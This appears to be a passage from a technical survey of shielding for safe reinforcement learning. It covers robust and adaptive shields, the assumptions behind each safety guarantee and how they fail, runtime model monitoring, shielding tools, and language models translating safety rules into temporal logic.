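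The method also has to rule out transitions that never appeared in the sample. Even if a thousand tries all ended in the same cell, another outcome may still be possible. The designer must therefore know either which transitions can occur or a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every possible transition. In the second case, the program rules out unseen transitions if the lower ends of the intervals for the observed outcomes add up to more than $1-p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\tau=0.00005$, this takes 1,055 tries if they all have the same outcome.

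The most demanding requirement is a simulator that can start from any state and try any action there. It only has to simulate the parts of the environment that matter for safety. The safety model for one version of Pac-Man has 4,624 states, so sampling an action 1,000 times in every state takes about 4.6 million samples. The accidents that show which actions are dangerous happen in the simulator. A fixed set of earlier records could also be used, but only if it covers the relevant states and actions.

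The experiments used two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid with bombs and a media-streaming task, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required level of safety in every case where a shield could be computed. In a version of Pac-Man with slippery movement, too few samples made the intervals so wide that not even the safest policy provably met the limit, so no shield existed. A shield that used observed frequencies instead of intervals often violated the limit with small and medium samples, although it frequently earned a high reward.

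The robust shields resulted in lower reward when samples were small, but as the samples grew, the reward came close to that of a shield computed from the true probabilities. The safety measurements are rather coarse because each evaluation covered only 15 episodes. A single violation lowered the measured safety to 93%, while one rule required 99%.

### Why a cautious shield starves itself of data

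An agent without a simulator has to collect its data in the real environment, and a robust shield can stop it from doing so. Before the drone first tries to head north, the interval for the probability of a crash runs from almost 0 to 1. The shield blocks the action, so the drone never tries it and the interval never shrinks.

Under the 10% limit, the shield would allow the action after 160 tries with 8 crashes, at 95% confidence in this one interval. Even if heading north carried no risk, the shield would allow it only after 36 tries without a crash. The shield cannot distinguish an action that is known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried, so it treats them alike.

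Brorholt and colleagues address this problem in their August 2026 paper on adaptive shielding. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent always starts from the same state and cannot jump to others, so it may cause real accidents as it learns. Their algorithm combines Q-learning with repeated updates of the shield:

1. Every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates all transition probabilities from the recorded counts and computes a new shield.
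2. In 95% of steps, the agent takes the action it currently rates highest among those the shield allows.
3. In the other 5% of steps, it picks a random action, which may be one that the shield blocks.

The third step deliberately gives up some protection to collect more data. When Brorholt and colleagues limited the random choice to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield permitted one route, so it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

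A designer can also encourage exploration by changing which end of the interval the shield uses. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses 10% and allows it. The optimistic shield allows almost everything at first and blocks an action only after it has led to enough bad outcomes. This solves the shortage of data but exposes the agent to more danger early on.

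### How the estimate affects the shield

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating probabilities from counts. The first is a smoothed point estimate, which adds imaginary observations to each possible outcome (nine in their experiments). The second, called linearly updating intervals, treats a wide starting interval as if it came from about ten earlier observations, and moves both ends towards the observed share as data comes in. If the data contradicts the interval, the starting interval counts for less. The third uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each estimate. The table shows the results of all three methods for the drone, with a starting interval of almost 0 to 1 for the second and 95% confidence for the third.

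| Estimate of the crash risk | No tries | 5 crashes in 100 tries | 50 crashes in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed point estimate | 50% | 11.9% | 5.8% |
| Linearly updating interval, upper end | Almost 100% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Hoeffding interval, upper end | 100% | 18.6% | 9.3% |

Only the Hoeffding intervals come with a statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data. They are also the widest, and in some experiments they never became narrow enough for the shield to find an action below its risk limit. The linearly updating intervals can become too narrow, because they shrink as $1/n$ while the random error in an observed share shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. In the drone example, the upper end of the interval falls below the true risk of 5% in about 8% of samples with 1,000 tries, and in about a third of samples with 10,000 tries.

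The smoothed estimate can be as cautious as an interval, because it assigns a 50% risk to an untried action with two possible outcomes. In a grid where an ant has to walk around a predator, an agent using this estimate hardly ever left the area around its starting point.

All three estimates converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but a shield can prevent it from doing so. Even with perfect estimates, the shield here would not limit the total risk of an episode, because it applies a fixed threshold at each decision. It allows an action if, by taking it, the agent could still keep the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

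### Violations with the adaptive shield

The main experiments used a robust shield with linearly updating intervals and averaged the results over 100 runs. Brorholt and colleagues calculated how likely the final policy was to produce an unsafe episode:

| Environment | Probability of an unsafe episode |
|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 8.3% |
| Ant walking around a predator | 4.5% |
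| Grid with sinkholes | 3.6% |
| Choice between a safe and a risky road | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 3.9% |

Agents without a shield took the risky road, where 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, and almost always crashed into the gravity well. In most environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with a shield that used the true probabilities.

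The aircraft example shows how a cautious shield can end up less safe. The agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often, so the intervals along that route became narrow. Unexplored routes had wide intervals and looked more dangerous, even where they were safer, so the shield kept the agent on the known route. Learning how the other aircraft moves also took more data than learning about fixed obstacles, so the shield often found no action within its 5% limit and had to allow the least bad ones.

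Updating the shield more often did not reliably help. With updates every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, the aircraft's rate of unsafe episodes rose to 12.9%, and the ant's average reward fell from about 5 to −11. A shield computed after only a few hundred episodes may confine the agent to the routes it tried first. In the gravity environment, frequent updates removed all violations, but the agent earned a negative reward.

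The horizon had a clearer effect. Near the gravity well, 47.1% of episodes were unsafe with a horizon of 6 steps, compared with 1.5% with a horizon of 200. The reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2. On the risky road, the shield did not prevent the danger with a horizon of 75 steps or less.

Brorholt and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, either starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it gradually or directing the random actions towards states the agent has rarely visited.

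### Separate data for growing and certifying a safe set

When a program counts transitions separately for each state, data from one state does not help estimate the transitions of another. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) let states share data in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, which also lets the method handle continuous states. They look for a *probabilistic controlled invariant set*, a set $\Omega$ of states in which the agent can remain for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from any starting point in the set. This set is a counterpart of the winning region that tolerates some risk.

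The designer has to supply a list of features $\phi(x,u)$ that describe a state $x$ and an action $u$. The central assumption is that all transition probabilities are linear in these features, with unknown coefficients. The probability of landing in $\Omega$ is then also linear in them, so a program can estimate it by regression. For a horizon of one step, the shield uses the lower confidence bound

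$$\ell(x,u)=\hat\theta^{\top}\phi(x,u)-\beta\,\sigma(x,u).$$

The first term is the estimated probability of staying in $\Omega$. The term $\sigma(x,u)$ is large where the data provides little information about the relevant features, and $\beta$ sets the level of confidence. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the risk bound $\beta(s)$ above. The shield allows an action if $\ell(x,u)\ge1-\varepsilon$.

The program finds $\Omega$ much as it would solve a safety game. It starts with all the states that satisfy the safety rule and repeatedly removes those in which no action passes this test.

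The confidence bound holds for a set chosen in advance, but this search uses the data to choose the set. The final set may therefore have passed only because of random errors in that data. To address this, Hashimoto and colleagues use one dataset to grow the set and a second, independent one to certify it. The program tests the finished set once on the second dataset and uses it only if every state passes. An invalid set then passes with probability at most $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the chosen confidence level.

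The second dataset, used for certification, must come from fresh episodes under a policy fixed in advance. If the program chose that policy using the latest shield or the agent's current policy, the two datasets would no longer be independent. The latest shield therefore cannot protect the episodes that certify a better one, and safety again conflicts with data collection. The agent also may not learn from the certification data, and each new candidate set requires a new batch. Before learning begins, the designer must supply an initial safe set, with safe actions for every state in it.

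If the certificate has a one-step horizon, the risk still accumulates over an episode. For longer horizons, the certificate covers a particular sequence of choices, so an agent that picks freely among the allowed actions at each step may lose the guarantee.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a car that must build momentum in a valley to climb a hill while staying within a permitted range of positions and speeds. They used 108 features and trained a deep Q-network and a SARSA learner 30 times each.

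| Learner | Runs without any unsafe step, unshielded and shielded | Runs that reached the goal, unshielded and shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 9 and 30 | 23 and 28 |
| SARSA | 9 and 30 | 23 and 20 |

The shield clearly reduced violations, although after 30 safe runs the true rate of unsafe runs could still be almost one in ten. SARSA reached the goal slightly less often with the shield, which Hashimoto and colleagues attribute to the shield blocking some of the fast movements that build momentum. They tuned the confidence term by hand instead of deriving it from the theory, so the formal guarantee does not cover these runs. The car also moves deterministically, which makes its transitions easier to learn than those the method is designed for.

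## What each guarantee assumes and how it fails

A shield's guarantee depends on assumptions about the environment, the rules and the sensors. If any assumption is false, even a correctly computed shield can let an accident happen.

### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Constructions | Assumptions | Can the user check them before use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violation at any time | Safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues; proved formulas; Bastani's backup policy | The model includes everything the environment can do, and the agent starts in a safe state | A program can check the proof. Tests can refute the model but not confirm it |
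| Limited risk over a whole run | Risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues; offline and online shields of Heck and colleagues | The transition probabilities are correct | Only by comparing the probabilities with data |
| Limited risk at each decision | Fixed threshold of Könighofer and colleagues | The transition probabilities are correct, and some action always meets the limit | The second assumption can be checked on the model, the first only with data |
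| No violation that is still avoidable once it comes within the horizon | Bounded prescience shielding | The simulator is exact | Yes for a game emulator, but the horizon that would cover every accident is usually unknown |
| A risk limit that holds with high confidence | *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*; certified sets of Hashimoto and colleagues | The data comes from the environment in which the agent will operate | The user can control how much data to collect and how, but not whether the environment later changes |
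| Fewer violations in experiments | Latent shielding; approximate model-based shielding | Real use resembles the experiments | Only by further testing |

Every row also assumes that the rules are complete and that the shield receives the correct state.

A limit at each decision does imply a limit for the whole run, though a loose one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that if every allowed action has a risk of at most $\lambda$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

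$$1-(1-\lambda)^n.$$

An agent that always uses action B in the four-step chain reaches exactly this risk, so no smaller bound could hold for all environments. The proof assumes that the agent has a safe start and never reaches a state where no action meets the limit. A $\delta$-shield always leaves the agent an action, because it always allows the safest one. But even that action may be very dangerous, so, as Scarbro and colleagues point out, the shield offers no bound on the risk over the whole run.

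Methods in the last row often have a theorem too, but its conditions are hard to establish. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety layer that adjusts each action until a learned cost function rates it as safe. After training, agents with this layer committed no violations in several difficult benchmarks. A formal guarantee would require the learned cost function to be perfect, which Zhao and colleagues say is hard to prove.

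### A wrong number in the model

Suppose the water tank's inflow can reach 2.5 litres a second, but the engineer wrote 2 litres into the abstraction. The shield still lets the agent open the valve just below 93 litres. If nobody draws water for the next three seconds, the level can reach

$$93+3\times2.5=100.5,$$

which is half a litre more than the tank holds. With the correct inflow, the shield would have forbidden opening the valve above 91.5 litres.

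Nothing in the synthesis reveals this mistake, because the program solves the same game and finds the same thresholds.

The error in the abstraction sets the threshold 1.5 litres too high, and it can also make the shield stop blocking actions altogether. At full inflow and with no outflow, the level rises by three one-litre bands in one of the first two seconds. The abstraction allows a rise of at most two, so the shield treats the game as won and allows every action from then on. This can happen at 50 litres, where the extra water does no harm, but if the agent later opens the valve at 99 litres, the shield will not stop it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that such an observation proves the abstraction wrong, but their shield does not report it.

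Errors in probabilities usually have more gradual effects. If action B in the four-step chain is assumed to have a risk of 0.1 but its true risk is 0.2, a risk-budget shield with a limit of 0.1 still allows B once, and the risk of the run is 0.2. Small errors at each step add up over longer runs, as they do in a learned world model.

### A missing rule

A shield enforces only the rules that someone wrote down. The tank's rules cover the water level and the valve but not the temperature. The shield would therefore permit a large inflow of cold water even if it could cool the tank to a temperature at which bacteria grow.

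Synthesis can expose rules that contradict each other, because then no shield exists, but it cannot expose omissions. Leaving out a rule, or something the environment can do, only makes the game easier to win. A successful synthesis is therefore no evidence that the rules or the model are complete.

Designers may even introduce such a gap to make the synthesis succeed. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion:

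$$G(\text{highwater}\rightarrow X\,\text{pump})\;\wedge\;G(\text{methane}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump}).$$

If high water and methane occur together, no pump setting satisfies both rules. The example therefore assumes, "for simplicity", that they never do. This makes a shield possible, but if both occur in the real mine, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

### A wrong reading of the state

A shield with a correct model and complete rules can still fail if it receives the wrong state. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 2 litres too low. The agent opens the valve at a reading of 92.9 litres, when the tank contains 94.9. Three seconds later the gauge reads 98.9, but the tank has overflowed because the true level would be 100.9. Every reading fits the abstraction, so the readings don't reveal the error.

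Cameras make this problem harder because a neural network has to work out the state from an image. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the network labels a pedestrian as a shadow, the shield checks the agent's actions as if the pedestrian were not there.

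### Tracking every possible state

Reliable sensors can still miss part of the environment, such as another robot behind a wall. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) presents a shield for such environments. The shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of all states the environment could be in, given the actions and observations so far.

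Suppose a robot is in cell 1 or cell 5 of a corridor and tries to move one cell to the right, but may slip and stay where it is. Its belief support, the set of cells it could be in, is then cells 1, 2, 5 and 6. If it next observes a door, and only cells 2 and 5 have doors, the belief support shrinks to those two cells.

The shield allows an action only if every belief support that could follow lies in the winning region. Here, that region contains the belief supports from which some policy avoids all bad states with certainty and eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield can ignore how likely each state is, because even a very unlikely bad state violates the requirement. It therefore only has to consider a finite number of sets of possible states, rather than infinitely many probability distributions.

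The designer therefore has to supply the possible transitions and a model of the observations, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that do not exist in reality, because they only make the shield stricter. If the shield also has to keep the goal reachable, the list of possible transitions must be exact, since the model's only route to the goal might depend on a transition that does not exist.

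Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks, such as reaching a goal without meeting a moving robot. The table gives the average number of violations per task over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode. In the last two rows, agents trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes before it was removed.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
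| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zero safety violations follow from the proof, because the shield had an adequate model of the simulated environment. An agent given the belief support (the set of states it might be in) was still unsafe without the shield, because the belief support summarises the past but does not show where an action can lead. In one task, the shield at one point blocked two directions of movement, and the agent scanned its surroundings instead, which can shrink the set of possible states.

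The number of belief supports can grow exponentially with the number of states that look alike. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) therefore divides the shield into connected parts that each handle belief supports of limited size.

### When perception makes mistakes

The belief support is of little use when a neural network can confuse many states, because almost any state then remains possible after each image. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, found this problem in TaxiNet, which uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. When they applied the method of Carr and colleagues, the winning region was empty, and the shield blocked almost every run from the start.

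Alternatively, the network can output a set of likely states. Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction, which adjusts the size of this set on labelled test images so that it contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. This probability applies to new images that resemble the test images. But a new policy can lead the agent to different states, which can change the mix of images and invalidate the guarantee.

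Scarbro and Mangal avoid this dependence by estimating the error rates for each true state separately. They count how often the network gives each label in each state and calculate Clopper–Pearson intervals from the counts. Their shield then tracks the range of probabilities these intervals allow.

In an example with their numbers, an aircraft is left of the line with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise right of it. The network reports "left" with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if this is true, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is false. After such a report, Bayes' rule gives a probability of at least

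$$\frac{0.4\times0.7}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}\approx0.54$$

that the aircraft is on the left. The most favourable values give 0.87. If steering right is safe only from the left side, the shield uses 0.54. It allows the action at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6.

The experiments assumed that the aircraft's movements were known exactly. The table compares several shields on TaxiNet and on a grid where 50 states produce only three different observations. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action. Each figure comes from 200 runs. For shields with a threshold, the table uses the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

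| Shield | TaxiNet: failed, stuck | Obstacle grid: failed, stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5%, 91.5% | About 1–2%, 98–99% |
| Belief support | No winning region | About 1–2%, 98–99% |
| Single estimate of the error rates | 35.5%, 15.5% | 16%, 52% |
| Intervals for the error rates | 25.5%, 21.5% | 6%, 80% |

The shield with intervals had fewer failures than the one with a single estimate, though a quarter of the TaxiNet runs still failed. It also got stuck more often. The shields with the lowest failure rates avoided failures by stopping nearly every run.

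The formal guarantee for the interval shield is also weak. If the intervals are correct and each allowed action is safe with probability at least $\beta$, the probability of staying safe for $H$ steps is at least $\beta^H$ in these tasks. For TaxiNet with $\beta=0.95$ and 20 steps, the bound is 36%, while 66% of the runs avoided failure. Guaranteeing 99% would require $\beta\approx0.9995$, and because the camera is so noisy, the shield would probably block almost every action.

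On a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, all the shields that could be computed performed about equally well, with 97% to 99% of runs safe. This suggests that a better camera or network might help more on TaxiNet than a more elaborate shield would.

### Explicit assumptions and false confidence

One argument for guarantees that depend on a model is that their assumptions are written down. An engineer can measure the tank's inflow and compare it with the figure in the abstraction. An agent trained without a shield also depends on real conditions resembling those in training, but nobody has listed which conditions matter. Georgescu and colleagues add that implicit assumptions make it hard to find out why a specification has no solution or why a shield prevents an agent from finishing its task.

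Several experiments tested systems that the accompanying theorems did not cover. Li and Bastani ran far fewer simulations than a useful bound required, and Goodall and Belardinelli did not measure whether their world model was accurate enough. The papers discuss these gaps, but a user who knows only that a method has "safety guarantees" could easily miss them.

False confidence does the most damage when it leads people to remove other safeguards. If a tank's shield fails, an overflow drain still prevents a flood, unless someone left out the drain because they trusted the shield. When a shield fails, the agent may also never have learned to avoid unsafe actions on its own. In an experiment by Carr and colleagues, agents that suddenly lost their shield still committed fewer violations than agents that never had one, but they had thousands of episodes in which to adapt. A deployed agent that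 no longer learns could not adapt in this way.

A conditional guarantee is therefore useful, but it should supplement other safeguards and come with a list of its assumptions. It is more useful if a program also checks those assumptions while the agent operates.

### Checking the model at run time

*ModelPlex*, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, produces such checks from a verified model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains the need for it: a safety proof applies to a real machine only to the extent that the model describes that machine adequately. The monitor compares successive sensor readings and tests whether the model could have produced the change between them. For the tank, with level $\ell$ now and $\ell'$ a second later, the test would be

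$$0\le\ell'-\ell\le2\ \text{ if the valve is open},\qquad -1\le\ell'-\ell\le0\ \text{ if it is closed}.$$

If a reading fails the test, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the example of stopping the robot, so that it at least does not drive into an obstacle.

The test would detect an inflow of 2.5 litres a second the first time the level rose by more than 2 litres in a second. If this happens at 50 litres, there is plenty of time to close the valve and correct the model. If it first happens just after the valve opens at 92.9 litres, the next reading is 95.4 litres and the alarm comes too late. Closing the valve then would break the three-second rule, and keeping it open for two more seconds would raise the level to 100.4 litres.

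The delay is inherent in the method because a monitor detects a deviation only through its physical effects. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that its monitors detect these effects as early as possible, but it guarantees recovery within the model only if the fallback could have intervened when the deviation began. Designers can allow for the delay with a larger safety margin.

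The monitor misses some errors entirely. The gauge that always reads 2 litres too low passes the test, because the differences between its readings are correct. A missing rule produces no unusual readings either. Wrong probabilities are hard to detect quickly, since a single gust of wind is consistent with a risk of either 5% or 10%.

Georgescu and colleagues go further and repair the specification automatically. Their specifications list the assumptions about the environment separately from the rules for the agent. When an observation violates an assumption, the program does the following:

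1. It pauses the agent.
2. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened.
3. A synthesis program tests whether the agent can still obey all its rules under the weaker assumptions.
4. If it can't, the learning program weakens the rules as well.
5. The synthesis program computes a new shield.

Georgescu and colleagues tested this on the mine pump and on Seaquest, and report near-optimal reward and perfect compliance with the specification. But a repaired specification may demand less than the original. If methane and high water occur together in the mine, the program has to weaken one of the two pump rules, either letting the mine flood while there is methane or letting the pump run and risking an explosion. Either change removes the contradiction, so the designer has to decide in advance which danger is worse. Pausing the agent while the program computes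 a new shield also helps only if the delay is harmless, and the water in a mine keeps rising during the pause.

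## Engineering effort and computation compared

A shield's guarantee depends on rules, models and fallback actions that people have to supply and a computer has to turn into decisions. If an expert spends the time to build a good abstraction, the shield needs less computation. A shield that uses a learned world model doesn't need that expert, but it does need labelled examples of accidents and much more computation at every step.

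### What people have to supply

The last column of the table assumes that the environment and the safety rules stay the same and that only the agent's task changes.

| Construction | What people supply | Where formal-methods expertise is needed | What a new task can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game | Rules in temporal logic, an abstraction, a function that maps observations to its labels | Rules and abstraction | The finished shield |
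| Shield from known probabilities | Unsafe states, a model with transition probabilities, a horizon, a risk threshold, a fallback | Model | The finished shield |
| Grid for a continuous system | A simulator or equations with bounds on disturbances, safe states, cell widths | Little, if a tool builds the grid | The finished shield |
| Proved formula | Equations of motion, a formula for the safe actions, an invariant, a fallback, a proof | Almost everything | The formula and its proof |
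| Look-ahead in a given simulator | A simulator that a program can copy and run forward, a test for unsafe states, a horizon | None | Everything |
| Backup policy | An exact simulator, the backup policy, the states in which it works forever | The proof for those states, unless it is as simple as a parked car | Everything |
| Neural world model | Safety labels for visited states, training episodes that include accidents, a horizon, a number of simulations, a tolerated failure rate | None | The world model, but not the safety critics |
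| Model learned from counts | A safety rule, an observation function or list of states, a risk limit, data from a simulator or from real episodes | Little | The model, where the data covers the states the new task visits |

Most of these items carry over to a new task because, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, the specification is independent of the agent's learning objective. A shield that keeps a delivery drone away from buildings also works for a drone that photographs the same streets. The safety critics in a world model are an exception, because a new task policy requires new critics.

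If the rules change instead, designers can reuse part of the work. A grid-based shield needs a list of the cells that each action can lead to, and this list doesn't depend on which cells are forbidden. For the simulated vehicle of Corsi and colleagues, computing the list took 2 minutes 12 seconds on the coarsest grid and 9 minutes 35 seconds on the finest. New rules would require repeating only the next step, computing the shields for the individual obstacle positions, which took another 1 minute on the coarsest grid and 9 minutes 25 seconds on the finest.

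According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, two jobs in particular need an expert. One is writing the model in a language such as PRISM, which many people who train agents have never done. These languages describe transitions with general rules instead of listing every state, such as "if the drone is not at the northern edge, heading north moves it one cell north with probability 0.95". The other is deciding which details the model can leave out without weakening the guarantee.

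The engineering time for these jobs is unknown. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* mentions "substantial engineering effort" but gives no working hours and no user study. Könighofer and colleagues list the need for a model as a drawback of shielding but also give no figure, and Corsi and colleagues measured only computing time. Statements about which construction takes less work, including those in the table, are therefore based on judgement.

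A probabilistic logic shield, which Ascari and colleagues describe as background to their own method, asks for less. The user writes logical rules such as "driving forward is unsafe if there is an obstacle ahead", and a neural network can supply the probability of each fact, here that there is an obstacle. From these, the shield computes the probability $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ is safe in state $s$. It then changes the agent's policy $\pi$ to

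$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b}P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the agent is equally likely to drive forward or brake, braking is always safe, and the network estimates an 80% probability of an obstacle. Driving forward is then safe with probability 0.2, so the shield lowers the probability of choosing it from 50% to $0.1/0.6$, or about 17%. The rules cover only the next action, so the user needs no model of how the environment changes. To look several steps ahead, the user would have to write future transitions into the rules, which Ascari and colleagues say may be "cumbersome to specify exactly".

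### From environment to action mask

Tempest, a tool published in 2021, computes shields for environments with transition probabilities. It extends Storm, a model checker, which is a program that calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a property. Users originally ran Tempest from the command line, then had to read its output into their Python training code themselves. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, published in June 2026, adds Tempestpy, a Python library that makes this connection. Shielding an agent with it takes six steps:

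1. The user writes a PRISM model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. To guard against the worst case, the model can let an adversary choose outcomes instead of assigning probabilities to them.
2. The user states the safety property, for example by asking for the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.
3. The library computes the risk of every action in every state and stores the results.
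4. The user sets a threshold, such as 0.05, and the library classifies every action with a higher risk as unsafe. A new threshold requires no new risk calculation.
5. The user writes a translation function that turns each observation into values for the model's variables. If the model divides distances into bands, this function does the rounding.
6. During training, a wrapper around the environment looks up the current state and gives the agent an action mask, a list with a true or false entry for each action.

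If no action meets the threshold, the mask allows the actions with the lowest risk. For a post-shield, the user also supplies a function that picks the replacement for an unsafe action. It can return the safest available action, the safe action that the agent rates highest, or a fixed action such as braking.

Users of the library must supply the model and the translation function. MinigridSafe removes both tasks for one family of environments. It extends Minigrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, with slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other agents that patrol or chase. It generates the PRISM model from the environment's definition, so the two match and no translation function is needed. It models a grid with other agents as a game in which those agents are opponents.

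The first experiment used a grid with lava and slippery tiles, and compared an unshielded agent with shielded agents at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Over five runs each, the shielded agents earned a high reward early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. In the second experiment, another agent patrolled the grid and the threshold was zero. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid being caught.

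These experiments confirm that the parts work together, but they don't test whether a newcomer could model their own environment, because the program generated both models. Tempest stores every state of a model individually, which limits it to small environments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists a more compact representation as future work, along with automatic translation for the robotics simulator Isaac Lab and for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments.

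Other tools help developers write the model and the property by hand. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) shows how to build a model in Python instead of PRISM. It recommends simulating some runs and drawing the states before any analysis, to catch modelling mistakes. For the property, *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a program that matches a sentence in restricted English to a template and fills in the corresponding formula. The researchers tested the formulas on randomly generated models and compared the results with the expected answers. Developers can test a fixed set of templates this way in advance, but when a language model translates freely, they need to check each new formula.

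### Rules written by language models

Tests of how well language models translate prose into temporal logic have given very different results. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026), current models translated most of the requirements perfectly or almost perfectly with only a few examples in the prompt. The models persistently mistranslated a few requirements, and in one of these they often reversed the "if-then".

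In a shield, that mistake could be fatal. The mine's pump must stay off when there is methane, which is $G(\text{methane}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump})$. The reversed rule is

$$G(X\,\neg\text{pump}\rightarrow \text{methane}),$$

which allows the pump to run in methane and forbids switching it off in clean air. Synthesis would not reveal the error. A pump that always runs satisfies both this rule and the rule against flooding, so the reversed version even removes the conflict that would have alerted the designer to a problem.

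Other automatic checks also miss most errors of meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translation system that combines a neural network with such checks. Of its formulas, 86.2% were well formed, satisfiable and not trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended rule, so at least 58% passed every check and were still wrong. Some general-purpose models, now old, did worse on the same test. Only 15.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's formulas and 14.7% of GPT-4o's were equivalent to the intended rule.

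*LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar gap with small models. Its method forces the output to follow the grammar of temporal logic and adds relevant examples to the prompt. For Mistral-7B, this raised the share of well-formed formulas from 10.0% to 92.8%, but the share with the right meaning rose only from 7.1% to 38.5%. The best variant produced formulas with the right meaning 40.0% of the time.

These tests may disagree partly because they require different things of a translator. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found that existing systems translate the logical structure of a sentence reliably but struggle to connect its words to a given set of states. For the water tank, a translator has to match "nearly full" to the water-level variable and to the right value. A shield needs this connection because a formula about the wrong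 variable does not enforce the intended safety rule.

These four papers test formulas but do not build shields from them. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, do build one, though for language models that use software tools rather than for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their input is a manual written for people, such as a company's rules for business travel. One rule requires the agent to check the distance before booking, and another forbids flights below 500 km. The construction has five steps:

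1. A language model, the translator, writes the rules about the order of actions in temporal logic and the rules about their details, such as the booking class, as constraints for a solver.
2. A second model writes example sequences of actions and labels each as compliant or not.
3. A program compares the labels with the verdicts of the translated rules and reports every disagreement. The translator then corrects the rules or contests the label.
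4. A third model settles the remaining disputes by consulting the manual. The loop ends when rules and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.
5. A synthesis program turns the temporal rules into a game and marks which actions are unsafe and which advance the task.

The finished shield blocks a forbidden booking and gives the agent instructions on what to do first. Anand and colleagues tested it on four sets of tasks with two commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5. They measured the share of tasks in which an agent complied with the manual on all five attempts. The shield raised this share in all eight combinations of task set and model, by 3 to 27 percentage points, to between 26% and 77%.

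Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with the examples does not prove the rules correct. The tests measured the agents' compliance rather than the accuracy of the formulas, so they do not show how many of the remaining failures came from mistranslated rules. The researchers translated the rules with Claude Opus 5, and compliance fell when they used weaker models. Each manual needs to be translated only once, and they used a $100-a-month subscription for this. During use, another language model converts the task description and some tool outputs into labels for the shield, costing up to 1.2 cents per task. Wrong labels can lead to wrong shield decisions, just as faulty sensor readings would.

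Much like the traffic-light shield, this method needs no abstraction of a physical environment, because its rules concern only tool calls and their results. For a robot, someone would still have to supply the abstraction, and none of these tests measures whether a language model could write a correct one.

### Computation in one worked case

A hypothetical environment has six variables with 20 values each, which gives 64 million ($20^6$) states. The agent has four actions, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead.

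A shield computed in advance uses the dynamic program for the smallest risk within a horizon. It updates the risk of every action in every state once for each step:

$$64{,}000{,}000\times4\times20\approx5.1\text{ billion updates}.$$

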